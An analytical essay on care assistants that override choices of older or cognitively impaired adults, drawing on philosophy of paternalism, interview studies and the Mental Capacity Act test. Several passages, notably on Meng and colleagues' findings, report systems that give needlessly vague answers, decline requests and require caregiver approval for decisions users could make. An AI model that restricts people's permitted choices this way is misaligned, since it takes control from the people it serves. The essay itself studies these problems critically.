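# Automated care assistants that intervene in a person's decisions: designing and checking them to serve that person's interests

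## What it means for a care assistant to intervene

A care assistant is an AI system, in software or in a robot, that supports an adult in daily living and can act on what it observes. It may remind someone to take a tablet, question a payment, withhold a second dose or call an ambulance after a fall. Often the person wants this help, but sometimes they have refused it or would refuse if asked. The system's designers have to decide in advance whether it acts anyway in those cases.

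Most of the adults concerned are old. Over half of people will at some point after 65 need help with at least two activities of daily living, such as eating, bathing and dressing, according to a US government estimate in KFF's *Who Are Direct Care Workers* (2026). Mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond normal ageing that falls short of dementia, tends to show in the *instrumental* activities of daily living, which include managing medication, preparing meals and housekeeping. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with the condition often struggle with phone calls, driving, bills and appointments, and that about a third of them develop dementia within five years. Other users are younger. Some have a learning disability and may have needed help with money and appointments all their lives, while others have a physical disability and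 may need physical help but no help making decisions.

The assistants have three parts. Sensors, such as a watch, camera, radar unit or microphone, take readings. Hand-written rules, a language model or both use the readings to choose what to do. The third part is the equipment that carries out the choice, such as a speaker, a messaging account, or the controls for a pill dispenser or door lock. *A New Era of Care* (2026), a report series by the National Council on Aging, an American advocacy organisation, separates plain assistive technology, such as a hearing device or a basic medication reminder, from AI-enabled tools that learn, predict and adapt to the user. These parts can be built into a robot. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch, a wheeled robot that rolls into a living room in New Hampshire several times a day and asks a 59-year-old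 man with dementia whether he wants to exercise.

### From observation to action

HK01's *人口老化｜長者安居協會推智能偵測 長者跌倒後10秒致電確認情況* describes a trial in Hong Kong that goes through the whole cycle. The Senior Citizen Home Safety Association has fitted fall detectors in nearly 500 homes of older people who live alone or as a couple. A radar unit, which takes no pictures, detects movement in an area of four metres by six (observation). Software classifies a pattern of movement as a fall (inference). The protocol then prescribes a two-way voice call within ten seconds to find out whether the person is bleeding or cannot move a limb (choice), and the service places the call (action). The person's answers are a new observation that restarts the cycle, and the next action may be to call an ambulance.

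Each step can fail in a different way. In the Hong Kong homes, piled-up belongings and narrow rooms blocked the radar signal, and no later step can recover a fall that the sensor never registered. An inference can be wrong even when the reading is correct. One man told Chang and colleagues that he wore a fall detector round his neck in bed, and that his family would ring when he hit it by mistake. The device had correctly registered a press of the button, and the error was to treat that press as an emergency.

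Language models let an assistant infer more things, so it can also get more things wrong. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, a survey of household systems that act without waiting for a command, list hallucination (invented facts) and brittleness (unpredictable failure in new circumstances) among these models' weaknesses. *MEMOR-E* (2026), a design for a robot that assists people with Alzheimer's disease, shows how an early mistake would affect later steps. In its test, one language model played nine fictional patients and answered ten questions about memory and sequencing. A second model sorted the errors by type and severity and roughly estimated the stage of impairment. A planning model then recommended reminders, a schedule, games or memory cues. The planner received numerical summaries, never the patient's own words. This protects privacy,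 but it also leaves the planner unable to notice if the estimate is wrong.

An assistant can make a bad choice even when its facts are correct. Suppose a man skips lunch because he is fasting, and the assistant correctly detects the missed meal and urges him every 15 minutes to eat. ConsumerAffairs, in a summary of the National Council on Aging's series, warns more generally that a system may choose what looks safe or efficient without considering the person's preferences, culture or tolerance for risk. The last step fails when the daughter's phone is off, or when the person hears a warning and does not follow it.

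Errors of omission are the hardest to notice, because a relative who receives no alert can't tell a missed fall from a night without one. In AI-CARING's *Researchers Highlight Ethical Issues for Developing Future AI Assistants*, the ethicist Jason Borenstein worries about a family that sets up a system, goes home and trusts that their relative is safe. Published accuracy figures do not always justify that trust. The Hong Kong association reports a detection rate of 100 per cent, based on only six falls. A detector that misses four falls in ten would still catch all six almost one time in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

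### The degrees of intervention

*Intervention* here means any act of the assistant meant to change, delay, prevent or replace a decision of the person it supports. The assistant need not have intentions of its own, because the purpose belongs to whoever wrote the rule, set the threshold or instructed the model. A language model can also develop a tendency to discourage people that nobody intended. This is a fault rather than an intervention, and it may do as much harm as a misjudged intervention but needs a different remedy.

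Two studies supply examples for nearly the whole range. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, collected accounts of how 45 people with cognitive impairment used conversational health apps, memory trainers and companions. Of the 45, 31 spoke for themselves, and a doctor or relative spoke for the other 14. Chang and colleagues showed storyboards of imagined cases involving household agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and the relative who cared for them.

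| Degree | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | States a fact that bears on the decision | An agent tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums (storyboard, Chang and colleagues) |
| Reminding | Brings back something the person may have forgotten | The Stretch robot nudges a man with dementia to eat lunch or drink water (ABC News) |
| Persuading | Argues for one option | An agent notices unpaid bills and recommends automatic payment (storyboard, Chang and colleagues) |
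| Delaying | Puts a pause between the wish and the act | A pop-up tells a woman that an issue is not hers to handle; she stops, without fully understanding why (Meng and colleagues) |
| Asking another person to confirm | Makes the act depend on someone else's agreement | A man cannot change the time of a reminder without a second person's face recognition (Meng and colleagues) |
| Refusing or withholding | Does not do or hand over what the person asks for | A pill dispenser keeps track of the doses it has released, to prevent an overdose (National Council on Aging) |
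| Alerting others | Tells relatives, care workers or emergency services | Health apps send abnormal readings straight to caregivers (Meng and colleagues) |
| Acting against a refusal | Goes ahead although the person has said no or is plainly trying to do otherwise | An agent locks the front door as a man with memory impairment tries to leave, and messages his wife (storyboard, Chang and colleagues) |

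The interventions are ordered roughly by how much of the decision they leave to the person, starting with those that leave the most. She can ignore information, a reminder or an argument. From delaying onwards, the assistant controls something she needs to act. Alerting others fits the order least well. A message to a daughter leaves her mother free to do as she likes, but nobody can take the message back, and some people would rather the assistant refused them than reported them.

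One act can also involve several degrees of intervention at once. In another of the storyboards, a woman with memory impairment is driving while arguing with her son about whether she still should. She calls her stop at a green light a one-time incident. The agent interrupts to say that last week she also veered onto the shoulder and almost missed a stop sign. The agent is giving information, but because it speaks in front of her son during the argument, it is also persuading and disclosing. Paternalism, which means interfering with a choice for the chooser's own good, can therefore occur in interventions much milder than locking a door.

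### Three invented episodes

The recurring cases from here on are invented, as is the woman they involve. She is 81, has mild cognitive impairment and lives alone. She has a radar fall sensor in her hall, a pill dispenser in the kitchen and a speaker that runs a language model. The assistant can message her daughter, ring a monitoring centre and temporarily hold payments from her bank account.

One afternoon she tells the assistant to send £1,800 to someone she has never paid before. She says the money is for the roof and the man is coming back at four.

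One evening the dispenser releases her blood-pressure tablet and she leaves it in the tray. She tells the assistant that the tablets make her dizzy and that she is not taking one tonight.

Just after two in the morning, a sensor detects that a woman has fallen. When the care assistant speaks to her, she says that she is all right and that nobody should wake her daughter, but ten minutes later she is still on the floor.

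The assistant has incomplete information in each of these cases. The roofer may be honest. The dizziness may be a side effect that her doctor ought to hear about, and she may be resting before she gets up. Her diagnosis does not establish whether she can make these decisions herself. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made, so she could have it when deciding about the tablet but lack it after a blow to the head.

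### Where intervention begins and ends

Help that a person has asked for is not an intervention. If the 81-year-old woman asked for a reminder at eight every evening, the reminder carries out her decision. The same reminder would be an intervention if her daughter had set it up without asking her. Relatives do sometimes control the settings. One woman told Meng and colleagues that her son had configured some of them and checks "what can be turned on and what shouldn't".

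A person's requests can also conflict. Suppose she told the assistant in spring to hold any payment to a stranger, whatever she might say on the day. If the assistant now holds her payment to the roofer, it follows her earlier request but blocks her current one. This is still an intervention because it stops a present decision, but she authorized it herself in spring, which would not be true of a hold set up by her daughter.

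Silence is harder to classify. An assistant that sends the £1,800 without comment has made one outcome much more likely than another, yet it has only done what she told it to do. Under the definition, silence counts as intervention only when somebody designed it to steer her, for instance by hiding a bank's notice that she would have wanted to read. But the intervention logic, meaning the rules, models and thresholds that determine when the assistant intervenes and how strongly, produces silences as well as warnings. For example, if the threshold for questioning a payment is £2,000, the assistant pays the roofer without comment.

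Default settings work in the same quiet way. Once automatic payment is on, her bills are paid unless she objects, and a person who has trouble with bills would find it hard to object. Chandra and Navneet describe a principle of "decide-to-delegate", under which people choose which decisions to hand over and can always take them back. The man who could not move his own reminder without a second face in front of the camera could no longer take that decision back.

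An assistant may remind a person ten times to take a tablet. Each repetition is still a reminder as long as there is reason to think that she has not heard or has forgotten. Once she answers that she is not taking the tablet tonight, she has made a decision, and further repetitions can only serve to change it. They are then poor persuasion, because they add no reasons and work by wearing her down. Her answer turns reminding into persuasion, so an assistant with no record of her answers cannot tell which it is doing. Small interventions of different kinds also add up. One woman with mild impairment complained to Meng and colleagues that tasks she could once finish alone now involved many steps and other people, with limits on chatting time and less information.

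A vague answer is harder to classify. A man in the same study asked whether his dizziness was serious, and the system replied that "there could be many possibilities" and that he should contact a doctor. If the system had no basis for saying more, this was an honest report of uncertainty, not an intervention. If it could have given a useful answer, but a rule made it vague so that he would not act on it, the system was withholding it. Users cannot tell the two cases apart from the transcript because the wording is identical, so somebody has to look at the rules and instructions behind it. The man trusted the system more for its caution, and a physician in the study praised systems that admit to being unsure, but another man was tired of being sent to the doctor when he only wanted a general idea.

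Some memory trainers hold back an answer for a different reason: to keep the person's mind in use. One woman's app asked her whether she had eaten and at what time, and let her recall it slowly before it told her anything. She did not object, but the app still delayed the answer she had asked for, so by the definition this counts as a mild intervention. That seems right, because another participant said of the same design, "This kind of care makes me suffocate," and no longer wanted the app.

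### What is in use in 2026

Fall alarms are already an established product. WTOP News' *Technology to Prevent Falls for Seniors* (2026) describes pendants that detect a fall and automatically call relatives or emergency services. Camera- and sensor-based systems are more established in institutions than in private homes. Dutch care homes already use fall-detection software from Kepler Vision Technologies, but its first trial in ordinary Dutch homes began only in May 2026, with ten participants, as IO+'s *First AI fall detection system for homes in the Netherlands* (2026) reports. In Dorset, England, six care homes tried sound and motion sensors that alert night staff. Falls dropped by 49.2 per cent across five of the six, according to the council's own data, reported in Aletihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعزز الطمأنينة ويقلص المخاطر في دور الرعاية*.

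Talking companions have also reached ordinary homes. The best documented is ElliQ, a tabletop device with a moving, lit head that starts conversations, asks how its owner slept and gives medication reminders. New York State's Office for the Aging has given it free to more than 900 older residents, according to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). In March 2026 Washington State opened it to eligible Medicaid recipients, including adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, reports an average of 60 interactions a day in a pilot there, with 95 per cent of participants reporting less loneliness (*ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients*, 2026). These figures don't show whether reminders came at the right moment or what the device did when someone said no.

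Robots lag well behind. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen et al., 2025) divides care robots into two overlapping groups: physically assistive robots, which fetch, carry or lift, and socially assistive robots, which talk and keep company. The Stretch robot that a university laboratory is piloting in New Hampshire has wheels and a body, but its reported work there is prompting people. ABC News calls a home robot that is both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream". *MEMOR-E* has so far been tested only with fictional patients.

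Products on open sale mostly remind and alert. But Meng and colleagues recorded confirmation locks and refused requests in systems that people were already using, and about half of those people had mild impairment. Information about how well any of these tools work comes largely from their makers. One company claims 99.5 per cent accuracy for a fall-detecting camera. The National Council on Aging repeats that figure as the company's claim, and found very few rigorous independent evaluations of home-care tools of any kind.

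## Autonomy, protection and the case for overriding a choice

An assistant overrides a choice when it blocks what a person has decided to do, or does something that person has refused. Holding back the £1,800 payment to the roofer would override the 81-year-old woman's choice, and so would ringing her daughter after she has asked it not to. Respect for autonomy is the usual reason against such acts, but philosophers mean at least three things by autonomy, and these lead to different answers about the roofer's payment.

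### What autonomy is

The simplest account of autonomy is non-interference, meaning that a person is autonomous as long as nobody stops her from doing what she chooses. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from John Stuart Mill's version, which holds that nobody may tell another adult, for his own benefit, not to do what he chooses with his life, and that force is legitimate only to protect others. Taken literally, this rules out holding the payment even if the roofer is a thief. The account is easy to apply because an assistant's records show whether it blocked anything. But it works poorly for cases of deception. If the roofer invents a leak, the woman is still free to do as she likes, but he has more control than she does over what happens to her money.

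A second account treats autonomy as authorship. A decision is the woman's own if she understands the relevant facts, considers them in light of what she cares about and decides for herself. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, distinguishes autonomy in this sense from freedom, and argues that a robot that never interferes with its owner may leave her free without respecting or promoting her autonomy.

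Few people usually reflect that carefully, and many people with dementia can't. *Ethical dilemmas concerning autonomy* (Smebye, Kirkevold and Engedal, 2016), a Norwegian study of nine people with moderate dementia who wanted to live at home, draws on less demanding accounts of autonomy. George Agich's *actual autonomy* depends on identification, meaning that a choice is a person's own if it fits the kind of life she recognises as hers, whether or not she can argue for it. Ronald Dworkin held that only the values a person had before dementia can give her life as a whole meaning. Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed, because people with dementia still value things and may be able to rank what they value.

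Smebye and colleagues also distinguish *choice autonomy*, the ability to decide, from *agent autonomy*, the ability to carry a decision out. A man with a spinal injury may be able to make all his own decisions but carry out few of them alone. If his assistant refuses a request, he can't do the task himself, so the refusal restricts him more than it would someone who can walk to the shop.

The third account is relational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* traces it to feminist philosophers who objected to an ideal of autonomy that seemed to require people to repudiate their relationships. They held that people develop the ability to decide for themselves through relationships with others, and that bad relationships can damage it. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (Kropf, 2025) applies this account to dementia. Friends and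 relatives can help work out what a person wants when she can no longer express it. They should base decisions on her values instead of their own, and be ready to give their reasons.

On the first account, the assistant interferes if it calls the daughter about the roofer. On the relational account, the call may be how her mother normally makes up her mind about money, or it may be a betrayal, and the assistant can't tell which from a contact list. Someone whose family bullies her also counts as less autonomous on the relational account, which makes overruling her easier to justify, even though she may have more reason than most people to guard the choices she has left.

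### Paternalism and the dignity of risk

Under Gerald Dworkin's classic definition, which Liedo adopts, interference is paternalistic only if the reasons for it refer exclusively to the person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. A bank that holds a payment to limit its own losses is therefore not acting paternalistically, and an alert that exists so that the person's daughter can sleep isn't paternalistic either. Smebye and colleagues treat conflicts between the autonomy of a person with dementia and that of the relative who cares for her as a separate dilemma from conflicts about preventing harm or doing good.

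Paternalism is *soft* when it interferes with a choice that may be uninformed or involuntary, and *hard* when the choice is both informed and voluntary. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes soft paternalism as the doctrine that interference can be justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a narrower version, in which a state may interfere only when it needs to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. In the roofer case, the narrower version would let the assistant hold the money while somebody finds out whether the woman knows whom she is paying and for what. If she knows that the price is high and wants this man anyway, the payment goes through, whereas a hard paternalist could keep holding it.

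Here, "soft" and "hard" paternalism differ in the kind of choice being interfered with, not in the force used. Locking the front door is soft paternalism if the man trying to leave believes he is late for a job he left in 1990. Repeatedly urging a woman, however kindly, to take a tablet she has refused for good reasons is hard paternalism. Smebye and colleagues also use "soft" for helpers who persuade gently or shield people from poor choices.

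People who object to overprotection often appeal to the *dignity of risk*. Emily Shea Tanis and Clayton Lewis, whom Meng and colleagues cite, use the phrase to argue that people with cognitive disabilities should go on making choices and taking reasonable risks, rather than being shielded from risk as a class. The idea covers only reasonable risks, so it still allows some interventions. But the possibility that someone might get hurt isn't enough to justify intervening, because the same is true of most things that other adults do without asking anyone.

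### The argument for overriding, and its weak points

In its basic form, as Arneson presents it, the case for paternalism is that somebody who is able to stop a person's self-inflicted harm has no reason to hold back. A more careful version has five premises.

1. The choice risks serious harm to the person.
2. The choice is not fully her own.
3. Interfering would prevent the harm.
4. Nothing milder would prevent it.
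5. The interference would cost her less than the harm.

All five have to be true. A hard paternalist drops the second, and then has only the consequences to justify overruling a decision that is fully hers.

What counts as serious harm depends on who is judging. Smebye and colleagues list the dangers that others see when someone with dementia lives at home: nutrition, falls, hygiene, medicines, fire, getting lost, fraud and isolation. An assistant working from that list could find a reason to step in on almost any day, and a day on which the person did nothing would look like a success. The assistant should instead consider what this person stands to lose, by her own standards, and how likely the loss is. Missing one blood-pressure tablet usually does little damage, but stopping some of these drugs suddenly is dangerous, so the assistant would have to know which drug it was. Lying on a hall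 floor for hours with a broken hip would be serious by nearly anyone's standards, probably including hers.

Whether a choice is fully someone's own is harder to judge, because observers can find a defect in almost any choice. People decide when they are tired, rushed or badly informed. If someone has a diagnosis, her relatives may also treat disagreement as a symptom and consider her lucid only when she agrees with them. Appeals to what she "really" wants carry the same risk. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes correcting a judgement that is mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from correcting it by a standard wholly outside her point of view. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply, because nobody can inspect an ideal self, and a daughter who tries to describe her mother's may describe her own instead.

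A soft paternalist can answer by requiring a specific defect, such as a false belief, a threat or sudden confusion, that someone could detect without knowing what she decided. The roofer's return at four would be a reason to look for pressure even if she had decided not to pay. But her dizziness is a sensible reason for leaving a tablet in the tray. Whether she has the capacity to decide is a separate question.

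Even when an override is well founded, the harm may still happen in another way. If the assistant holds a woman's transfer to a roofer, she can pay him in cash. She can also stop telling the assistant things. One man whose system told him it was recording said to Meng and colleagues, "I don't dare to say everything." Liedo reports that older people may change their behaviour when a camera or robot monitors them, and that people lose trust in a robot they find invasive. Arneson states the general objection that allowing paternalism as a policy does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than refusing it altogether. This objection is stronger against a machine than against a relative, because a daughter can override a choice once without adopting a policy, while an assistant's rule is a policy from the start and may run in thousands of homes.

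Long-run effects probably differ between interventions. A two-hour hold on a large first payment happens rarely and may stop a loss that is hard to reverse, while nagging about tablets gives the person a reason every evening to unplug the speaker. But neither Meng and colleagues nor Smebye and colleagues measured whether overruling people made them safer.

The claim that nothing milder would work often depends on what somebody has built or thought of. If an assistant can only alert the daughter, alerting her will always look necessary. One of the Norwegian cases shows the same problem without a machine. A home-care worker found Mrs I, a widow with dementia, lying fully dressed under her covers in the morning. Mrs I said that she had been up early and did not need to wash. The worker doubted this, and Mrs I had faecal incontinence and frequent urinary infections. But insisting seemed "disrespectful",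 so the worker got on with other tasks. Mrs I's daughter sometimes managed to help her mother shower, but she and the worker had met only twice in two years, and no written plan described how to handle the mornings. The worker saw a choice between insisting and giving up, but could have phoned the daughter, who knew another approach.

Still, sometimes there is no time for a milder step, or it does not work. Telling someone a fact does not inform her if she can't follow it or forgets it a minute later. An assistant can try the milder step first and allow it as much time as the danger permits. Before four o'clock it can tell the woman why the payment looks risky, and offer to look up the firm or find a second quotation. After the fall it can ask her to move her legs, and then ring the monitoring centre, which she did not mention when she ruled out waking her daughter.

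The last premise assumes that interference can be weighed against the harm it would prevent, and some philosophers reject this comparison. Arneson describes the view that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when its consequences are good. Dworkin finds both a utilitarian argument in Mill, which supports only a presumption against interfering, and an argument from the absolute value of free choice, which he holds still allows some paternalism. A soft paternalist can add that the right protects a person's own decisions, so if a fraudster has in effect made the decision for her, stopping the payment does little to override a choice of her own.

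The harm also depends on who interferes, and how. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, argue that people usually wash and use the toilet alone to keep their dignity, so a robot's help may humiliate them less than a human's. This argument is philosophical and does not show how people feel when a robot washes them, but it is a reason not to assume that a human is always the gentler choice. People also accept some losses to avoid larger ones. Smebye and colleagues studied people who accepted dependence on others so that they could stay in their own homes, and concluded that paternalism could be justified in such care. Quantifying these losses is a further problem.

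The premises lead to a different conclusion in each invented episode. They don't justify overriding her refusal of the tablet, since one missed dose is unlikely to matter much and she has a good reason, which her doctor should hear if she agrees. They justify a short hold on the payment if there is some sign of deception or pressure, but not once she understands the worry and still wants to pay. The case for overriding her choice is strongest after the fall, but even then the premises support first calling somebody who can talk to her, and waking her daughter only if that fails.

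### Who may override: three positions

Liedo concludes that the care robot in her example should not act paternalistically without human supervision. Her example is ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to build a robot that brings objects, helps with eating and drinking, calls relatives, runs exercises and collects health information for caregivers. Its intended users are older adults who are mentally competent and do not depend on others for care.

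Liedo gives several reasons. The users are competent, and nothing about their situation defeats the presumption that they can run their own lives. Other people remain involved in their care and can handle the hard conflicts. She also relies on the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho's argument that the right to interfere comes from a relationship. A parent may forbid a child more sweets, but a stranger who did so for the child's own good would be overstepping. A robot like ROB-IN cannot have the kind of relationship that gives a parent this right. In Liedo's own example, a relative who tries to keep salt off the plate of someone who should avoid it might be acting legitimately, but it doesn't follow that a robot would be.

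The weak point is the meaning of "human supervision". Liedo allows a robot to take part in paternalism that humans direct, if the humans' act would itself be acceptable. A daughter who ticked a box in spring has given some direction, but she is hardly supervising the assistant at two in the morning. Getting a human to supervise also means telling someone what is happening, which the person may have refused to allow. In the case of the woman on the floor, even a strict reading of the rule would let the assistant pass the problem to the monitoring centre, but someone would have to accept that this call is also an intervention.

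A relational view of autonomy can allow more interference. Liedo holds that some interference with what a person wants leaves that person's autonomy intact, because people reach autonomous decisions together with others they trust. Kropf goes further for people with dementia. He argues that if relatives act on the values someone held earlier and can justify what they do, they preserve her autonomy even when she can't take part in the conversation. He thinks robots can support relational autonomy to a certain extent, but limits this claim to early dementia. The risk is that a family will call any interference "support". Kropf's requirement guards against this only if somebody asks the relatives to justify their decision by the person's own values.

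*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) makes the test depend on the person's considered values, whoever is interfering. It describes each way of living open to someone as a list, *b*, of "functionings", meaning things that she can do or be. Which lists she can reach depends on her resources *x*, her own characteristics *c*, her society *s* and how she uses her resources *f*, so that *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). *Q* is the set of all the lists she can reach. A function *v* scores each list on each thing that matters to her on reflection, without adding up the scores. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of lists in *Q* that no other list in *Q* beats, where one list beats another if it scores at least as high on every count and higher on at least one.

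An act towards her is permissible only if it meets two conditions. First, if any of her options keeps her above a minimum in basic matters such as health and bodily integrity, the act must leave her at least one such option. Second, for every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), the new set *Q*′ must contain some *b*′ that is at least as good by her own values (*v*(*b*′) ⪰ *v*(*b*)). An assistant that cuts off a fraudulent call removes an option from *Q*, but her considered values would never favour that option, so the second condition still holds. Blocking every payment to a new payee could violate the second condition if she values running her own house.

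London and Heidari separate *v* from *u*, the passing preferences on which people sometimes act. To illustrate the difference, they adapt an earlier writer's story in which a woman wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in conversation that she steps onto the downtown one, and her friend pulls her off. The friend's act is justified paternalism because it meets four conditions. He knows what she would choose if she could make a well-informed, considered choice. She is unaware of a fact that would change her decision. There is no time to tell her. Pulling her off the train burdens her no more than the wrong journey would. If he had injured her or stopped the whole train, he would have failed the last condition.

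London and Heidari's example for older adults is fraud. Someone thinking calmly about how scams work on people's feelings might set up a system to cut off scam calls, delete scam texts or stop her from buying gift cards after such a message. London and Heidari consider such systems permissible chiefly because the person starts them herself, to guard against behaviour she can foresee, and because there are limits on how long and how far they restrict her. This is a form of advance instruction, and it deals with the hardest of the four conditions, knowing what she would choose, by letting her say so. They give monitoring as an example of unjustified paternalism, in which a relative who cares most about safety installs a system that reports on someone who cares more about privacy. If she gives in because she fears losing the relative's help, the arrangement is coercive as well as paternalistic.

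They expect justified paternalism to be rare, because people who interfere are often too sure they know what someone else values. They also warn against turning the model into software that checks its own compliance.

| Position | Adults it covers | What can justify an override | The payment to the roofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liedo on ROB-IN | Competent and not dependent on care | An acceptable decision by a human, in which the robot only takes part | The assistant may warn her, but may not block the payment on its own |
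| Relational view, as in Kropf | People with early dementia | People close to her who act on her values and can give their reasons | It turns on whether the daughter can justify a hold from her mother's values |
| London and Heidari | Competent adults | The four conditions, most easily met if she set up the restriction herself | A hold may stand if she asked for it in advance, or if there is no time to explain |

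The woman in the examples falls between these groups because she has a diagnosis other than dementia and may be competent to make some decisions but not others. To apply any of the three positions, somebody has to establish which people and decisions it covers.

### What people with cognitive impairment report

How much harm an override does is partly a factual question, and people who live with such systems can help answer it. Meng and colleagues interviewed users or their caregivers for 35 to 55 minutes each about the products they used. Of the 45 users in the study, 28 used health-management apps, about half used medical question-answering assistants, 15 used memory or thinking trainers and 12 used companions, often in combination. The 22 users with mild impairment all spoke for themselves, while caregivers spoke for three of the 12 with moderate impairment and all 11 with severe impairment.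 These caregivers were seven doctors and seven relatives according to the paper's text, but six doctors and eight relatives according to its table.

Three researchers coded the transcripts and grouped what the systems did into five mechanisms. They classed one, cognitive engagement, as *enabling* because it keeps the user thinking, and the other four as *protective* because they limit what the system says or what the user can do alone.

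| Mechanism | What the systems did | What people valued | What people disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability constraint | Gave general advice, stressed uncertainty, declined risky requests | Less exposure to confident misinformation | Too little information for everyday decisions |
| Human oversight | Asked the user to involve a relative or clinician, or required it | Somebody identifiable is accountable | Needing approval for manageable decisions |
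| Cognitive engagement | Asked questions and gave hints before answering | A man worked out step by step where he had left his medicine | Questions that went on when the user was tired |
| Relationship regulation | Ended long chats, suggested a break or other people | Doctors hoped that it would protect human contact | Being sent to people when the AI was more convenient |
| Risk transparency and control | Announced recording, showed warnings, let relatives set permissions | More oversight of privacy risks | A notice about recording that a man did not understand and that made him uneasy |

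Almost all the people with mild impairment, and many of those with moderate impairment, described conflicts between these mechanisms and what they wanted. A 67-year-old man said that he could decide some things himself, but the system still told him to consult his family. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he added. The same man welcomed his system's caution about his dizziness, so no single level of protection would suit him in both cases.

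Users and caregivers also judged the mechanisms differently. People with mild impairment cared most about their own judgement, dignity and part in decisions, while caregivers cared most about controlling risk, having predictable systems and being able to oversee what happened. Meng and colleagues argue that requiring confirmation settles in advance who decides when someone's ability is uncertain, and does so in the caregiver's favour. In *Care, Autonomy, and Technology Workshop Report*, Salem, Hertog and colleagues (2023) observe that people who receive care tend to have the fewest ways to influence the technology used on them, and that some cannot choose or contest it at all.

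The contrast is less clear than it looks because the 14 caregivers whom Meng and colleagues list and quote were describing other people, most of them severely impaired, not the 31 who spoke for themselves. A doctor thinking about a severely impaired patient may favour more control than a mildly impaired man wants for himself without the two disagreeing about any actual case. Smebye and colleagues could compare views of the same case because they interviewed both a relative and a professional for each of their nine people with dementia. But they observed the people with dementia instead of interviewing them in the same way, so the study has the least evidence about the person's own view.

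### When the complaints stop

Meng and colleagues found almost no such complaints about the systems in the accounts of people with severe impairment, and they warn against taking this as good news. A restriction may seem to work better as impairment progresses because the person is losing the ability to notice it, compare it with anything else or object to it. Caregivers then judge the system instead, and a design may get better reviews the more it shuts the person out of her own decisions.

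The same silence could have other explanations. More impaired people used the systems less, so they had fewer chances to run into restrictions. They also wanted less from the systems. One relative said that a man who used to ask many questions now mainly checked his reminders. Other people had taken over the tiring parts for them. "We basically click for him, and he just follows," another relative said. Doctors or relatives also often checked the AI's advice before the person acted on it. People may also get used to a system.

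The one direct account of such a change suggests adaptation. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said he would once have been quite angry at such limits, but now that he could feel himself slowing down, the limited information was "just right for me". His view deserves the same respect as the complaints of people with mild impairment. A relative's remark that a severely impaired woman "just does whatever she's told" is much weaker evidence, because it is equally consistent with her being content, resigned or unable to understand.

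The study's design makes it impossible to choose between these explanations. Meng and colleagues were careful to draw conclusions about feelings only from people who spoke for themselves. Nobody with severe impairment did, so the study could not have recorded resentment in that group even if every member felt it. The researchers also saw each person only once. They inferred the fading of complaints by comparing different people at different stages, and nobody has yet observed it in one person.

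The whole study has other limits. Doctors screened the patients, who came from health centres and hospitals in particular places, and families elsewhere may involve themselves differently. Participants described past use from memory, a weakness in a study of memory impairment, and the researchers did not check the accounts against logs. Interviews after the 38th produced no new categories, which suggests that the list of mechanisms is fairly complete for this group but doesn't show how common each complaint is among users in general. Although interviews can show that people feel overruled and why, they can't show how many falls, frauds or overdoses the same restrictions prevented.

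Meng and colleagues recommend listening to people while their impairment is mild, following them over time, and counting how often users start an exchange, contest a suggestion or change it. This is a reason to keep a record of the 81-year-old woman's present objections. If she protests about a held payment this year but accepts the same hold without objecting in three years, the record of her earlier protest may be the only thing that prompts anyone to ask whether she has changed her mind.

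## Decision-making capacity and what a machine can tell about it

Whether the 81-year-old woman's protest about a held payment should settle the matter depends partly on whether she can make the decision about the payment herself. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for this. Other countries have different rules, but the Act's test is short, and judges have applied it to hard cases for nearly twenty years.

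### The test in the statute

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken "all practicable steps" to help her, without success, or merely because her decision is unwise. Overpaying for a roof, for example, is not by itself evidence that she can't make decisions about roofs. The official commentary on the Act gives two examples of help: finding a place where the person is comfortable, and bringing in an expert who can help her express her views. In *Capacity*, a set of training slides, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2021) adds that the person never has to prove her own capacity.

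Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, "at the material time", she cannot make the decision for herself because of an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. The cause may be temporary, so concussion after a fall can count, as can dementia. A person's age or appearance does not establish a lack of capacity, nor does a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. In legal proceedings, incapacity must be shown to be more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities").

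What it is to be unable to decide comes in section 3 of the Act. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by talking, signing or any other means.

A person can understand the information relevant to a decision if she can follow an explanation of it in simple language or pictures. That information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding. Retaining it for a short time can be enough, so a woman who made a decision about a roofer in the afternoon may have been able to make it even if she had forgotten him by the next morning. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this test of capacity "functional" because it concerns how the person decides.

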